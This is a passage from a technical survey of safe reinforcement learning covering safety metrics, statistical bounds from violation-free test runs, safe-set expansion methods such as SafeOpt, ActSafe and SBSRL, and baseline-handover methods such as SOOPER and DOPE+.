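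None of these numbers measures whether an agent's unsafe steps within an episode are consecutive. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposed a measure that does, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, an evaluator divides the length of the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost by the length of the episode. The evaluator then takes the largest of these values in each batch of episodes and averages them over a whole training run or a third of it. Optionally, the average includes only the worst batches.

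In the paper's illustration, two agents approach a forbidden zone and have similar total costs. One stays in the zone for 8 steps in a row, while the other's longest stay is 3. If each episode lasts 50 steps, dividing the longest stay by the episode length gives scores of 0.16 and 0.06. The paper describes the shorter visits as less harmful and more useful, since an agent learns where the boundary is by crossing it briefly.

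EMCC suits hazards that get worse with exposure. It can misrank sudden hazards because it measures how long a violation lasts but not how severe it is. In a 1,000-step episode, a crash that takes one step scores 0.001, while slightly exceeding a speed limit for 25 consecutive steps scores 0.025, as if it were 25 times worse.

Taking the largest value in each batch may also make some comparisons unfair. In the paper's experiments on Circle2D, a simple environment it introduces, CPO and one Lagrangian method collect ten episodes per batch, while the other three algorithms collect one. If one episode in ten contains a long violation, a batch of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one such episode, compared with 10% for a batch of one. Two equally safe algorithms could therefore get quite different scores.

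Small differences in any of these measures may be unreliable, because most studies repeat each run only a few times. Kwon and colleagues used three random seeds and Belouadah and colleagues used five. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error for final scores was about 40% of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, their first three runs happened to give similar scores, which made the margin misleadingly narrow. In the CarButton results above, CPPOPID's lead over CSPO in epochs over budget is smaller than the standard deviation of either, so it may be due to chance. The gap in recovery time is too large to explain that way.

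### An agent that does little looks safe

An agent can keep its safety cost low by doing very little. On the CRAX task Humanoid Velocity, FOCOPS stayed within the cost budget throughout training but earned about a tenth of PPOLag's reward. The pattern is more extreme in the hardest version of Spider Lift, another CRAX task, where a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Five of the seven safety algorithms count as safe, with costs below 2, but finish with a reward of 0.1 or less. Ordinary PPO earns a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 136.

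This affects the overall rankings. PPOLag is the only algorithm that meets the budget on every task at the two harder levels, but it wins none of them. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, a method called CDT has the lowest violation rate in a grid world with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, but it almost never finds the goal.

Reporting reward alongside cost makes the extreme cases visible. It helps less with an agent that attempts only half of what it should, because a low reward can mean either that the agent avoids the task or that it tries and fails. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to count the situations in which the agent could have caused harm.

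Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, do this for robot arms in simulated kitchens and on tabletops. Each of their safety rules concerns an order of events. The rule for a stable grip, for example, is

$$\Box\big(\text{Grasped}\rightarrow(\text{StableGrasp}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{Released})\big),$$

which means that at every moment (□), if the robot has grasped an object, the grip must stay stable until (**U**) the robot releases it. The rule comes into play only when the robot picks something up, and each such occasion is a triggered event. The score is the number of violations divided by the number of triggered events.

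Suppose that in 100 attempts at a task, one robot arm picks up 2 objects and drops 1, while another picks up 100 and drops 10. The first arm looks ten times safer by raw count, but it fails in half of its triggered events (pickups), compared with a tenth for the second arm. If an arm never picks anything up, its failure rate is zero divided by zero, which is rightly undefined because the attempts provide no evidence about its grip.

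Huang and colleagues tested seven policies for robot arms in this way. On the tabletop tasks, the policies that succeeded more often also had fewer violations per triggered event. On the longer kitchen tasks, the more successful policies tended to have more violations per event, though with only five policies in that comparison, this could be chance. Greater activity alone doesn't explain the trend, because the score already adjusts for how much each policy attempts. Counting violations per opportunity also changes which dangers look most serious. Collisions were the most common violation overall, but in the kitchen tasks the robots were about as likely, per opportunity, to fail when letting go of an object as to collide with something.

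However, the ratio gives no credit for avoiding danger wisely. A robot that carries a glass around a crowded table is still active, but it has fewer chances to hit something than one that reaches across the table. Evaluators should therefore report the ratio, the number of triggered events, and whether the robot completed its task. The tests also covered finished policies and relied on exact object positions from the simulator. For a learning agent, evaluators would have to repeat the count at each stage of training, since an agent may start out cautious and trigger few events, then trigger many as its skill improves.

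### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a policy goes through *n* test episodes without a violation. If every episode independently has the same probability *p* of a violation, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

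The approximation is good when *n* is large. For the 128 test episodes in CRAX, the bound is 2.3%, so even a result with no failures is consistent with a policy that fails in one episode out of 43. To show with the same confidence that a policy fails less than once in a thousand episodes, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million.

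The bound assumes that every episode tests the same policy, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy. If the policy changes after every ten episodes, each version can have at most ten clean episodes as evidence. With *n* = 10, the exact formula gives a bound of 26%.

Pooling the episodes doesn't solve this. Suppose the episodes are independent but have different violation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The probability of a clean record is then the product of the terms $(1-p_i)$, which is at most $(1-\bar p)^n$, where $\bar p$ is the mean of the $p_i$. The 3/*n* bound therefore still holds for the average. A thousand clean episodes would show that the policies used so far had an average violation probability below about 0.3%. They would provide very little evidence about the next policy, which could be far more dangerous than any before it.

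A learning agent's episodes are also not independent, because what happens in one episode influences the policy in the next. Anytime-valid tests, which remain valid however often the tester looks at the data, address part of this problem, but they don't make evidence about old policies apply to a new one.

In a simulator, the remedy is to pause training, freeze the current policy and test it thoroughly. CRAX simulates about a million steps per second on its faster tasks, so 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take about three seconds. Testing 500 versions of a policy, one for each million steps of training, would take 25 minutes. A 1,000-step episode for CRAX's Point robot represents 8 seconds of real time. On a physical robot, 3,000 episodes of that length would take nearly seven hours, and testing all 500 versions would take 139 days of continuous operation. Testing a dangerous version would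 also harm the robot.

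## Expanding the set of behaviours known to be safe

Testing a dangerous policy on a robot can do harm, so a learner that must stay safe throughout has to judge a policy before running it, using data from other policies. The usual approach is to start with a small set of behaviours known to be safe, collect data only within that set, and add a new behaviour once the data show that it is safe.

### A one-dimensional example

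Suppose a machine has one adjustable setting, *x*, and a safety margin that depends on it. The machine is safe as long as the margin is not negative. Its engineers know that the margin is 1 at *x* = 0 and changes by at most 2 per unit of *x*. This limit is a Lipschitz constant, written *L*.

At any positive *x*, the margin is at least 1 − 2*x*, which reaches zero at *x* = 0.5. Every setting up to 0.5 is therefore safe, including those nobody has tried. The learner moves to 0.5 and measures a margin of 0.6. Beyond that point the margin is at least 0.6 − 2(*x* − 0.5), so the safe set now extends to 0.8. In general, the learner adds a new setting *x*′ if some setting *x* already in the set satisfies

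$$\ell(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge 0,$$

where ℓ(*x*) is the lowest margin at *x* that is consistent with the data.

If the true margin is 1 − 0.8*x*, the learner's next measurement, at 0.8, is 0.36, which extends the set to 0.98. Each move covers 40% of the remaining distance to the true limit at 1.25, so the learner approaches the limit without crossing it. If the machine becomes safe again above *x* = 2, the learner never finds out, because it would have to jump over the unsafe settings in between.

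All of this depends on the constant. If the margin can really change by 4 per unit, it could reach zero at *x* = 0.25, and the first extension to 0.5 may already be unsafe. The measurements may not reveal that the constant is wrong. Suppose the margin falls to 0.6 at *x* = 0.5 and then drops by 4 per unit. The learner has seen a change of only 0.4 over half a unit, well within its assumed limit, so it goes to 0.8, where the true margin is −0.6.

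Assuming too high a Lipschitz constant is safe but slows the expansion of the safe region. With a true slope of 0.8, a learner that assumes a slope limit of 2 passes *x* = 1 on its fourth move, while one that assumes a limit of 4 needs eight moves. Yang and colleagues argue that some form of continuity must be assumed, because a safe region can grow only if data from inside it are informative about what lies outside.

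### Noisy measurements and Gaussian processes

Real measurements are noisy, and the goal is usually to find the best setting as well as the safe ones. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, addresses both issues with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every input an estimate μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*), which is small near past measurements and larger far from them. SafeOpt assumes that the true function lies within μ(*x*) ± βσ(*x*) and uses the lower edge of this band as ℓ(*x*).

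In each round, SafeOpt expands the safe set by the rule above. It then considers the safe inputs that could be the best or could let the set grow, and tries the one with the widest band. An input can be the parameters of a robot's controller, in which case trying it means running a policy. If β is large enough for the band to contain the true function at every input in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt avoids unsafe inputs with at least that probability.

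Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*). But the algorithm searches a finite list of inputs. With 100 values per parameter, a controller with three parameters has a million possible settings, and one with ten has 10²⁰. The method therefore doesn't extend to neural-network policies with thousands of parameters.

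### Getting back again

SafeOpt can jump directly to any input it has certified as safe, but a robot has to pass through other states on the way. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, point out that certifying a state doesn't help such an agent unless it can also reach and leave that state safely. For example, a planetary rover might slide undamaged onto the level floor of a crater but be unable to climb out and explore anywhere else.

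Moldovan and Abbeel made the ability to return a condition of safe exploration in 2012, and Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause combined the condition with Gaussian processes in 2016. In the version by Murali and colleagues, the new safe set is

$$X_{\text{new}}=S\cap \text{Enter}(X_{\text{old}})\cap \text{Return}(X_{\text{old}}).$$

Here *S* contains the states that pass the margin test, "Enter" contains those that the agent can enter in one step from the old safe set, and "Return" contains those from which it can get back to that set. To find the states with a way back, the algorithm starts with every state in *S* from which one action leads into the old safe set. It then repeatedly adds every state in *S* from which one action leads to a state already found, until there are no more to add. The way back can be long, but every state along it must pass the margin test.

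This calculation requires the agent to know where each action leads, which Murali and colleagues assume. Their rover knows that driving north takes it north, but not which ground is safe. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) drops this assumption. Its learner estimates how the system moves, how likely each run is to stay safe, and how likely the run is to end where an operator can reset the system. The learner tries a new control only if pessimistic estimates of both probabilities are high enough. The reset matters for systems such as batch chemical reactors, which operators can often restart only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur.

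Yang and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires that the agent always have some way to continue without ever breaking the constraint. A rover parked permanently on the crater floor would satisfy it. However, they also assume that an experimenter can start each run from any state, which for a physical rover would mean that someone has to retrieve it.

### From safe states to safe policies

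Whether a policy keeps within its cost budget *d* depends on how the environment responds over a whole episode. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, deal with this by learning a model of the environment's dynamics. At any stage, many models are still consistent with the data. ActSafe judges each policy by the most harmful of them:

$$P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi,f),$$

where $\mathcal M_n$ is the set of plausible models after *n* episodes and $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the policy's expected cost if model *f* is correct.

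Say the budget is 25 and three models remain, which predict costs of 12, 18 and 31 for a new policy. The average prediction is about 20, but ActSafe rejects the policy because one plausible model puts it over budget. If later data rule out that model, the policy becomes available. A new policy can also enter the safe set by being close to one already in it. If π′ is in the set, ActSafe can add π when

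$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d,$$

where *D* limits how much extra cost the difference between their actions could cause. This is the rule from the one-dimensional example, with policies in place of settings.

ActSafe explores for a fixed number of episodes before it pursues reward. In each of these episodes, it runs the safe policy that visits the situations where its model's predictions are least certain. An agent that only pursued reward might never collect the data it needs to certify better policies outside its starting set.

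As and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every episode's policy meets the budget with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that after enough episodes the agent's policy is close to the best one it can reach by safe expansion. The number of episodes needed can be very large, because doubling the episode length raises their bound on it at least 64-fold.

ActSafe tested its Gaussian-process version on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole for ten episodes of exploration. This version incurred no safety costs. A version that planned with the average model instead of the worst one incurred them but finished with a higher reward.

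### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

Finding the worst of infinitely many plausible models is usually intractable, so practical versions of ActSafe approximate it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a finite number of randomly drawn models instead, and prove that this can be safe. If at least one of the drawn models is close to the truth, a policy that is safe in all of them with some room to spare is also safe in reality. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows:

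1. Before learning starts, draw *M* possible models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process.
2. Clip each model's predictions to the range that the data so far allow.
3. Among the policies whose cost is at most *d* − Δ in every one of the *M* models, and whose path is uncertain enough to be informative, choose the one with the highest predicted reward.
4. Run this policy for an episode, update the Gaussian process, and go back to step 2.
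5. When no safe policy is informative enough, stop and return the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

Step 3's requirement that the path be informative replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase. The requirement has no effect when the highest-reward policy already passes through unfamiliar situations.

Under the paper's assumptions, all the policies that SBSRL runs during learning, and the one it returns, meet the budget with probability at least 1 − 2δ, however many episodes learning takes. The budget limits expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed it.

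The guarantee depends on the number of samples *M* and the safety allowance Δ. Let ζ be the largest error that the closest sampled model may have. Vignola and colleagues require

$$\Delta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},\qquad M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, *T* is the episode length, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random disturbances. *B* is an assumed bound on how complicated the error in the initial model can be, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks.

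With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and disturbances of size 0.1, Δ is 200,000ζ. Setting aside only 5 of a budget of 25 therefore requires one of the sampled models to be within 0.000025 of the true dynamics everywhere. Even ignoring φ(ζ), the second formula with δ = 0.05 requires about 8,900 samples if *B* = 2 and about 200 million if *B* = 3.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process experiments. They describe the bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. That may well be right, but the evidence comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

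The experiments used the same pendulum and cart-pole tasks as ActSafe, with five random seeds. SBSRL met the constraint in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model broke it on both tasks. In these runs, SBSRL drew a fresh random prediction at each time step, which is cheaper than drawing whole models but falls outside the proof. In a separate comparison, Vignola and colleagues tried three ways of drawing the models:

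| How SBSRL draws its models | Pendulum reward | Cart-pole reward | Largest cart-pole violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before learning | −190.3 | −274.8 | 0 |
| Anew in each episode | −195.6 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| Fresh prediction at each step | −185.5 | −274.8 | 0 |

These are averages over the five seeds. The violation is small compared with the cart-pole task's limit of 1.5. Its reported mean and spread are exactly what would result if one run had exceeded the limit by 0.127 and the other four had stayed within it.

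The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. Its controller acted 60 times per second, using 45 numbers that combined recent measurements and commands. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, with a budget of 15, which allowed light contact. Vignola and colleagues first collected 25,000 real transitions, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but mediocre policy. SBSRL then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It earned more reward than the initial policy and, by their account, stayed safe throughout, while a version that used the average cost estimate had higher costs. However, their cost curves are averages over the three runs, so a single hard crash might not be visible.

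### Limits on growth and computing time

In all of these methods, a better model makes it possible to certify a larger safe set, and data from that set then improves the model. Yang and colleagues build on this dependence with an algorithm that alternates between finding the largest safe region under the current model and removing every prediction that data from that region can rule out. They prove that the region grows and the uncertainty shrinks until neither can improve further, a point they call the equilibrium of safe exploration. In the one-dimensional example with exact measurements, the equilibrium is the set of settings up to 1.25.

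Finding the least uncertain model exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does this efficiently in general, so their practical algorithm approximates it. They report no constraint violations on classic control tasks and convergence within a few iterations. Their theory covers deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

An equilibrium can still leave out most safe behaviours. The guarantees for ActSafe and SBSRL have the same limitation, because they compare the final policy only with policies that the learner can reach from its starting set through safe intermediate ones. A much better policy doesn't count if the learner can reach it only through unsafe ones. This limitation seems unavoidable for a learner that may never take a risk, and it makes the choice of starting set important for performance as well as safety.

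Computing time also limits the growth of the safe set. The time for a standard Gaussian-process update rises with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their agent moves on a finite grid, so they can store running totals for each cell and update only the cells near a new measurement. An update therefore takes the same time however much data the agent has.

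On simulated grids and real Martian terrain data, their method found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process method, in a fraction of the time and without a safety violation. However, it averages measurements from up to a distance λ away, which may differ from the true local value by as much as *L*λ, and more data doesn't remove this error. With *L* = 2 and λ = 0.1, the error could reach 0.2, so an estimated margin of 0.15 would never be enough on its own to certify a state.

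### Where the constants come from

The proofs assume that somebody supplies the right constants before learning starts. Fiedler and colleagues examined what happens to SafeOpt when this assumption fails, and found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the theoretically correct β with a convenient number such as 2, 3 or 4. SafeOpt is safe only if its confidence band contains the whole function in every round. This is a much stronger condition than covering about 95% of a bell curve, as a band of two standard deviations does.

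They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions, with 10,000 sets of noisy data for each. The function left the band in 27% of cases on average, with large differences between functions. They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function:

| How the experimenters set β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the theory, with the true complexity (10) | 0 |
| From the theory, with a complexity of 2.5 | 1,338 |

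The theoretical versions used δ = 0.01, which allows about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. All the runs used a valid Lipschitz constant (a limit on the function's slope), which the experimenters could calculate because they had created the function. A valid constant therefore didn't prevent SafeOpt from failing when β was wrong.

The "complexity" here is the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a number that is larger for functions that are larger or vary more rapidly relative to the Gaussian process's measure of similarity between inputs. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody currently knows how to derive a bound on this number from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases.

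Brogat-Motte and colleagues, whose method also uses such bounds, consider them a reasonable minimal assumption and suggest overestimating them when in doubt. Fiedler and colleagues object to this general approach because a large overestimate can stop exploration altogether, and because users can't tell whether a bound is an overestimate. Their objection seems right, and it also applies to ActSafe and SBSRL, whose proofs use the same kind of bound on the dynamics. In SBSRL, a larger bound also makes it harder to start, because the initial policy must be safe under every model that the bound allows.

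As a remedy, Fiedler and colleagues propose Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). It uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe input to try next. To decide what is safe, it relies on the Lipschitz constant and a known limit *E* on measurement error. After measuring *y* at *x*, it adds *x*′ if

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ge h,$$

where *h* is the lowest acceptable value. In the one-dimensional example, where *h* is 0, a measurement error of up to 0.1 would reduce the second extension from 0.8 to 0.75. If *L* and *E* are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe input, and a bad choice of β can only slow it down. In their experiments, LoSBO also outperformed the corrected SafeOpt on several classes of functions. But it loses SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable input, and they suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases.

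LoSBO replaces an assumption that engineers can't check with one that they sometimes can. The distance between a robot and a wall, for example, can't change by more than a metre when the robot moves a metre. For other quantities, *L* is much less obvious. Murali and colleagues suggest that estimating it from data can be more intuitive than estimating a complexity norm. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating it during learning when no violation is acceptable, because each measurement must already be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) mentions physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulation as sources for *L*. A simulator helps only if it responds at least as sharply as the real machine, and uncertainty about this is part of the sim-to-real gap.

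The remedy is also hard to extend from a directly measured margin to unknown dynamics, where small errors can grow at every step. An error that can grow by 10% at each step can grow almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Vignola and colleagues avoid this growth in their analysis by assuming that disturbances follow a bell curve. They note that if they relied on Lipschitz continuity instead, the data needed would grow exponentially with episode length.

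Finally, the learner needs a safe starting point. Brogat-Motte and colleagues need only one control that is known to be safe, which is realistic for many machines that can stand still. SBSRL needs a starting policy that is safe and leaves some of its budget unused. Such a policy can come from a simulator or past data, but collecting the data can itself be dangerous. In ActSafe's experiments with camera images, the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without penalties for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare this to an initial period under supervision, but on a robot without supervision it would be unsafe exploration.

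### Replacing Gaussian processes with neural networks

Gaussian processes become impractical with large amounts of data and many inputs, so both ActSafe and SBSRL have versions that use ensembles of neural networks, which learn the same dynamics from different random starting points. Where the networks disagree, the algorithm treats the model as uncertain. It either requires a policy to be safe according to every network or uses their disagreement to make its cost estimates more pessimistic.

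These versions lose the safety proof because SBSRL's theorem requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth, and nothing guarantees this for an ensemble. If a car has only driven on dry ground, five networks may all predict that it will brake normally on ice. Because they agree, the algorithm treats their prediction as reliable when it should be cautious, and checking the policy against all five adds no protection. Vignola and colleagues say that their neural version is a heuristic and does not inherit the theorems. It also has to learn to estimate long-run costs, and errors in those estimates can also let an unsafe policy pass.

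The results are still encouraging. After training on previously collected data, SBSRL with five networks stayed within the safety limit throughout learning on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task. It also earned more reward than SOOPER, which switches back to a cautious policy when necessary. In one task, larger ensembles stayed further below the limit but performed slightly worse. ActSafe had far fewer violations than competing methods when learning from camera images, but it exceeded the limit once in a set of harder tasks where rewards were rare.

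In both projects, judging policies by the worst plausible model led to safer learning than using the average. That is a good reason to judge policies this pessimistically even without a proof, but it doesn't show how often the ensemble will be wrong on an untested machine or in untested conditions.

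## Handing control back to a policy known to be safe

ActSafe and SBSRL check before an episode whether a policy is safe enough to run. Another family of methods lets the agent start an episode with a policy that might exceed the safety budget if left alone, then switches to a cautious baseline policy before the safety margin runs out. The baseline doesn't have to perform well, as long as it keeps the rest of the episode within the remaining budget.

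The main example here is SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues introduced in January 2026.

### When SOOPER switches

At each step, the agent's current policy proposes an action $a_t$. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a forecast of the cost still to come if the agent takes this action and the baseline takes over immediately afterwards:

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t).$$

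If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget *d*, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the baseline takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 6. If the discounted pessimistic forecast for the proposed action is 3, the total is 9 and the agent may act. If the forecast is 5, the total is 11 and the baseline takes over.

The forecast uses the baseline's future behaviour because the agent only has to be able to hand over safely after this action. A policy that would incur a total cost of 40 over a full episode can therefore run for a while under a budget of 10, whereas ActSafe would reject it.

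### Forecasting cost and planning ahead

Finding the most harmful plausible model is as intractable here as it is for ActSafe, so SOOPER predicts with its average model and adds a penalty to each step's cost in proportion to the model's uncertainty $\sigma_n$:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}.$$

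Here $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost per step, $d_x$ is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the model's confidence band, and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random disturbances. With $\bar C=1$, γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2 and disturbances of 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would add about 6 to the cost of each step, so until its model became extremely accurate, the agent would hand over control almost at once. In practice, λ is a setting to tune. When Wendl and colleagues varied it on a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the agent stayed consistently within the limit at higher values and earned more reward at lower ones.

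After each real episode, SOOPER updates its model and trains a new policy on simulated episodes. A simulated episode ends as soon as the baseline would take over, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. The agent therefore benefits from avoiding the switch only if it can earn more than that estimate by staying in control. The learning problem no longer has a separate constraint, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations makes the agent collect useful data while it pursues reward.

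On the cart-pole task and a simulated race car, a version that didn't end simulated episodes early still had high costs, because the agent received no training signal that it was triggering the baseline. When episodes did end early, the baseline took over less and less often as training went on.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues derive their guarantee, that every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ, from four assumptions:

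1. The random disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve.
2. The environment's response, the reward and the cost change at limited rates, and the designers know the limits.
3. The designers know a bound on how complicated the environment's response can be.
4. The baseline meets the budget from the start of an episode under every model that the designers initially consider plausible. In the real environment, its expected future cost from any state is also no higher than that of the best safe policy.

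The third assumption, that the model's confidence band contains the true dynamics, is open to the objection that Fiedler and colleagues raised against SafeOpt's confidence bounds.

The proof goes step by step. The baseline is safe at the start, and whenever an action passes the test, handing control back to the baseline at the next step would keep the expected total below the budget. The agent therefore either finishes within budget or hands over in time.

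This reasoning works when actions have predictable results, but it seems incomplete when they don't. Take the agent that has used 6 of its budget of 10, and ignore discounting. An action with a forecast of 3 might lead, with equal probability, to a state where the baseline's expected cost is 1 or to one where it is 5. In the bad state, if no policy has a lower expected cost than the baseline, the agent hands control to the baseline and the expected total is 11. In the good state, handing over control would give an expected total of 7, so the agent may keep control and use almost all of the remaining 3. If its total there reaches 9.9, the average over both cases is 10.45, which is over budget.

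The proof bounds the cost of a handover by averaging over all the states the action could lead to, but handovers are more common in bad states, so their cost can exceed the bound. The excess is small if single disturbances barely affect future costs, and the uncertainty penalty may cover it. Even so, this gap probably makes the formal guarantee weaker than the theorem states.

The second half of the fourth assumption, which concerns performance, is that the baseline incurs no more cost than the best safe policy in any state. If this fails, Wendl and colleagues say that SOOPER converges to the best policy it can reach safely with that baseline, which may be worse than the best safe policy overall. If it holds, their bound on regret over *N* episodes grows roughly as $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the environment. The average regret per episode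 then shrinks towards zero if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of *N*.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking robots, navigation around obstacles and the race car. They trained a cautious baseline in a version of each environment with altered physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then continued learning in the true version. SAILR, CRPO and a Lagrangian-type method started from the same baselines. They ran each algorithm with five random seeds and estimated costs from batches of 128 episodes.

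SOOPER's highest measured cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks. Its reward matched or exceeded that of every other algorithm that stayed within budget. It also remained safe when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, although the baselines had trained without such errors.

These are good results, but the costs are averages over batches of 128 episodes, which are too few to rule out rare accidents.

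SOOPER also learned the cart-pole task from small grayscale images and stayed within the limit. On a navigation task, it started from a baseline trained on 2 million recorded transitions and outperformed the other algorithms while remaining safe.

The hardware test used a race car and a tyre course like those in the SBSRL test, with a baseline from a simulator. The controller had to handle delays in the motors and the position measurements. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward. Its reported costs stayed within the limit throughout, although these are again averages over runs.

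### The price of a weak baseline

A baseline can be safe and still leave little room for learning. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, quantify this for environments with finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm, DOPE+, chooses a policy before each episode and doesn't switch midway. It needs a baseline and has to know the baseline's expected cost $C_b$. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the budget, and its regret over *K* episodes is at most about

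$$\frac{H^{2.5}\,S\sqrt{AK}}{d-C_b},$$

where *H* is the episode length, *S* the number of states and *A* the number of actions. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

With a cost budget of 10, a baseline policy with a cost of 5 leaves a margin of 5, while one with a cost of 9 leaves a margin of 1. The second baseline makes the regret bound five times larger. Since the bound on average regret per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, the agent would need 25 times as many episodes to get the same guarantee.

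The margin limits how much the agent can explore. Suppose the agent chooses randomly at the start of each episode between the baseline and a new policy with a pessimistic cost estimate of 15. If the baseline cost is 5, the agent can try the new policy in half of its episodes and still average 10. If the baseline cost is 9, it can do so in only one episode in six.

The bound may overstate the loss, because it is an upper limit and the lower limit that Yu and colleagues cite doesn't depend on the margin. Their constants are also very large. The extra cost that DOPE+ assigns to a little-known action includes a term of at least $10^4H^2S^2$ divided by the number of earlier visits. With ten states and ten steps, that term would fall to 1, the maximum true cost of a step, only after about 100 million visits.

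DOPE+ improves on *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), which proved a similar bound with $H^3$ in place of $H^{2.5}$. For episodes of 100 steps, the newer bound is ten times smaller. Yu and colleagues also noticed that DOPE's pessimistic margin can grow with more data, although DOPE's proof requires that the margin never grow. They call this a minor issue and fix it.

Too much pessimism has a similar effect to a weak baseline. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, DOPE's predecessor, it chose the baseline for long stretches because it rated unfamiliar actions as so unsafe. DOPE compensates by using optimistic estimates of both the reward and the environment's response, and it did much better in their simulations.

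SOOPER's bound also depends on the margin, although the short version of the formula doesn't show this. The margin is the smallest amount of budget left if the agent follows the best safe policy and hands over control at the worst moment. Part of the bound grows with the inverse square of this margin, so halving the margin makes that part four times larger.

A capable baseline can help with learning as well as safety. Wendl and colleagues made the goal in a navigation task harder to find by halving its size. SOOPER used a baseline that had learned to reach the larger goal. SAILR started learning from the same policy but used a hand-written braking routine as its backup. Both stayed within the safety limit, but SAILR learned more slowly. Two versions that learned their main policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, even though one of them could hand control to the capable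 baseline.

### Emergency stops and backup policies

MASE and SAILR are older methods that also interrupt the agent, but they do so under different conditions:

| Method | When it interrupts the agent | What happens next | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Cost so far plus the forecast reaches the budget | The baseline finishes the episode | Expected total cost |
| MASE | No action has a certified cost within the limit | An emergency stop returns the agent to the start | Actual cost at each step |
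| SAILR | The proposed action is riskier than the backup's by more than a threshold | The backup policy takes over | Probability of entering an unsafe state |

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) presents MASE, which is designed for cases where a single violation may be catastrophic. At each step, the agent may choose only actions whose highest plausible cost is within the current limit. That limit can be what remains of an episode's budget. The agent must then stay within the budget in every episode, which is stricter than SOOPER's limit on the average cost.

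If the agent reaches a state with no certified action, MASE ends the episode and penalises the action that led there. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest uncertainty among the actions available in that state. With a constant of 1, an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, while an uncertainty of 0.01 gives a penalty of 100. The penalty therefore grows as the agent becomes more certain that the state is dangerous. MASE recalculates old penalties as its estimates improve.

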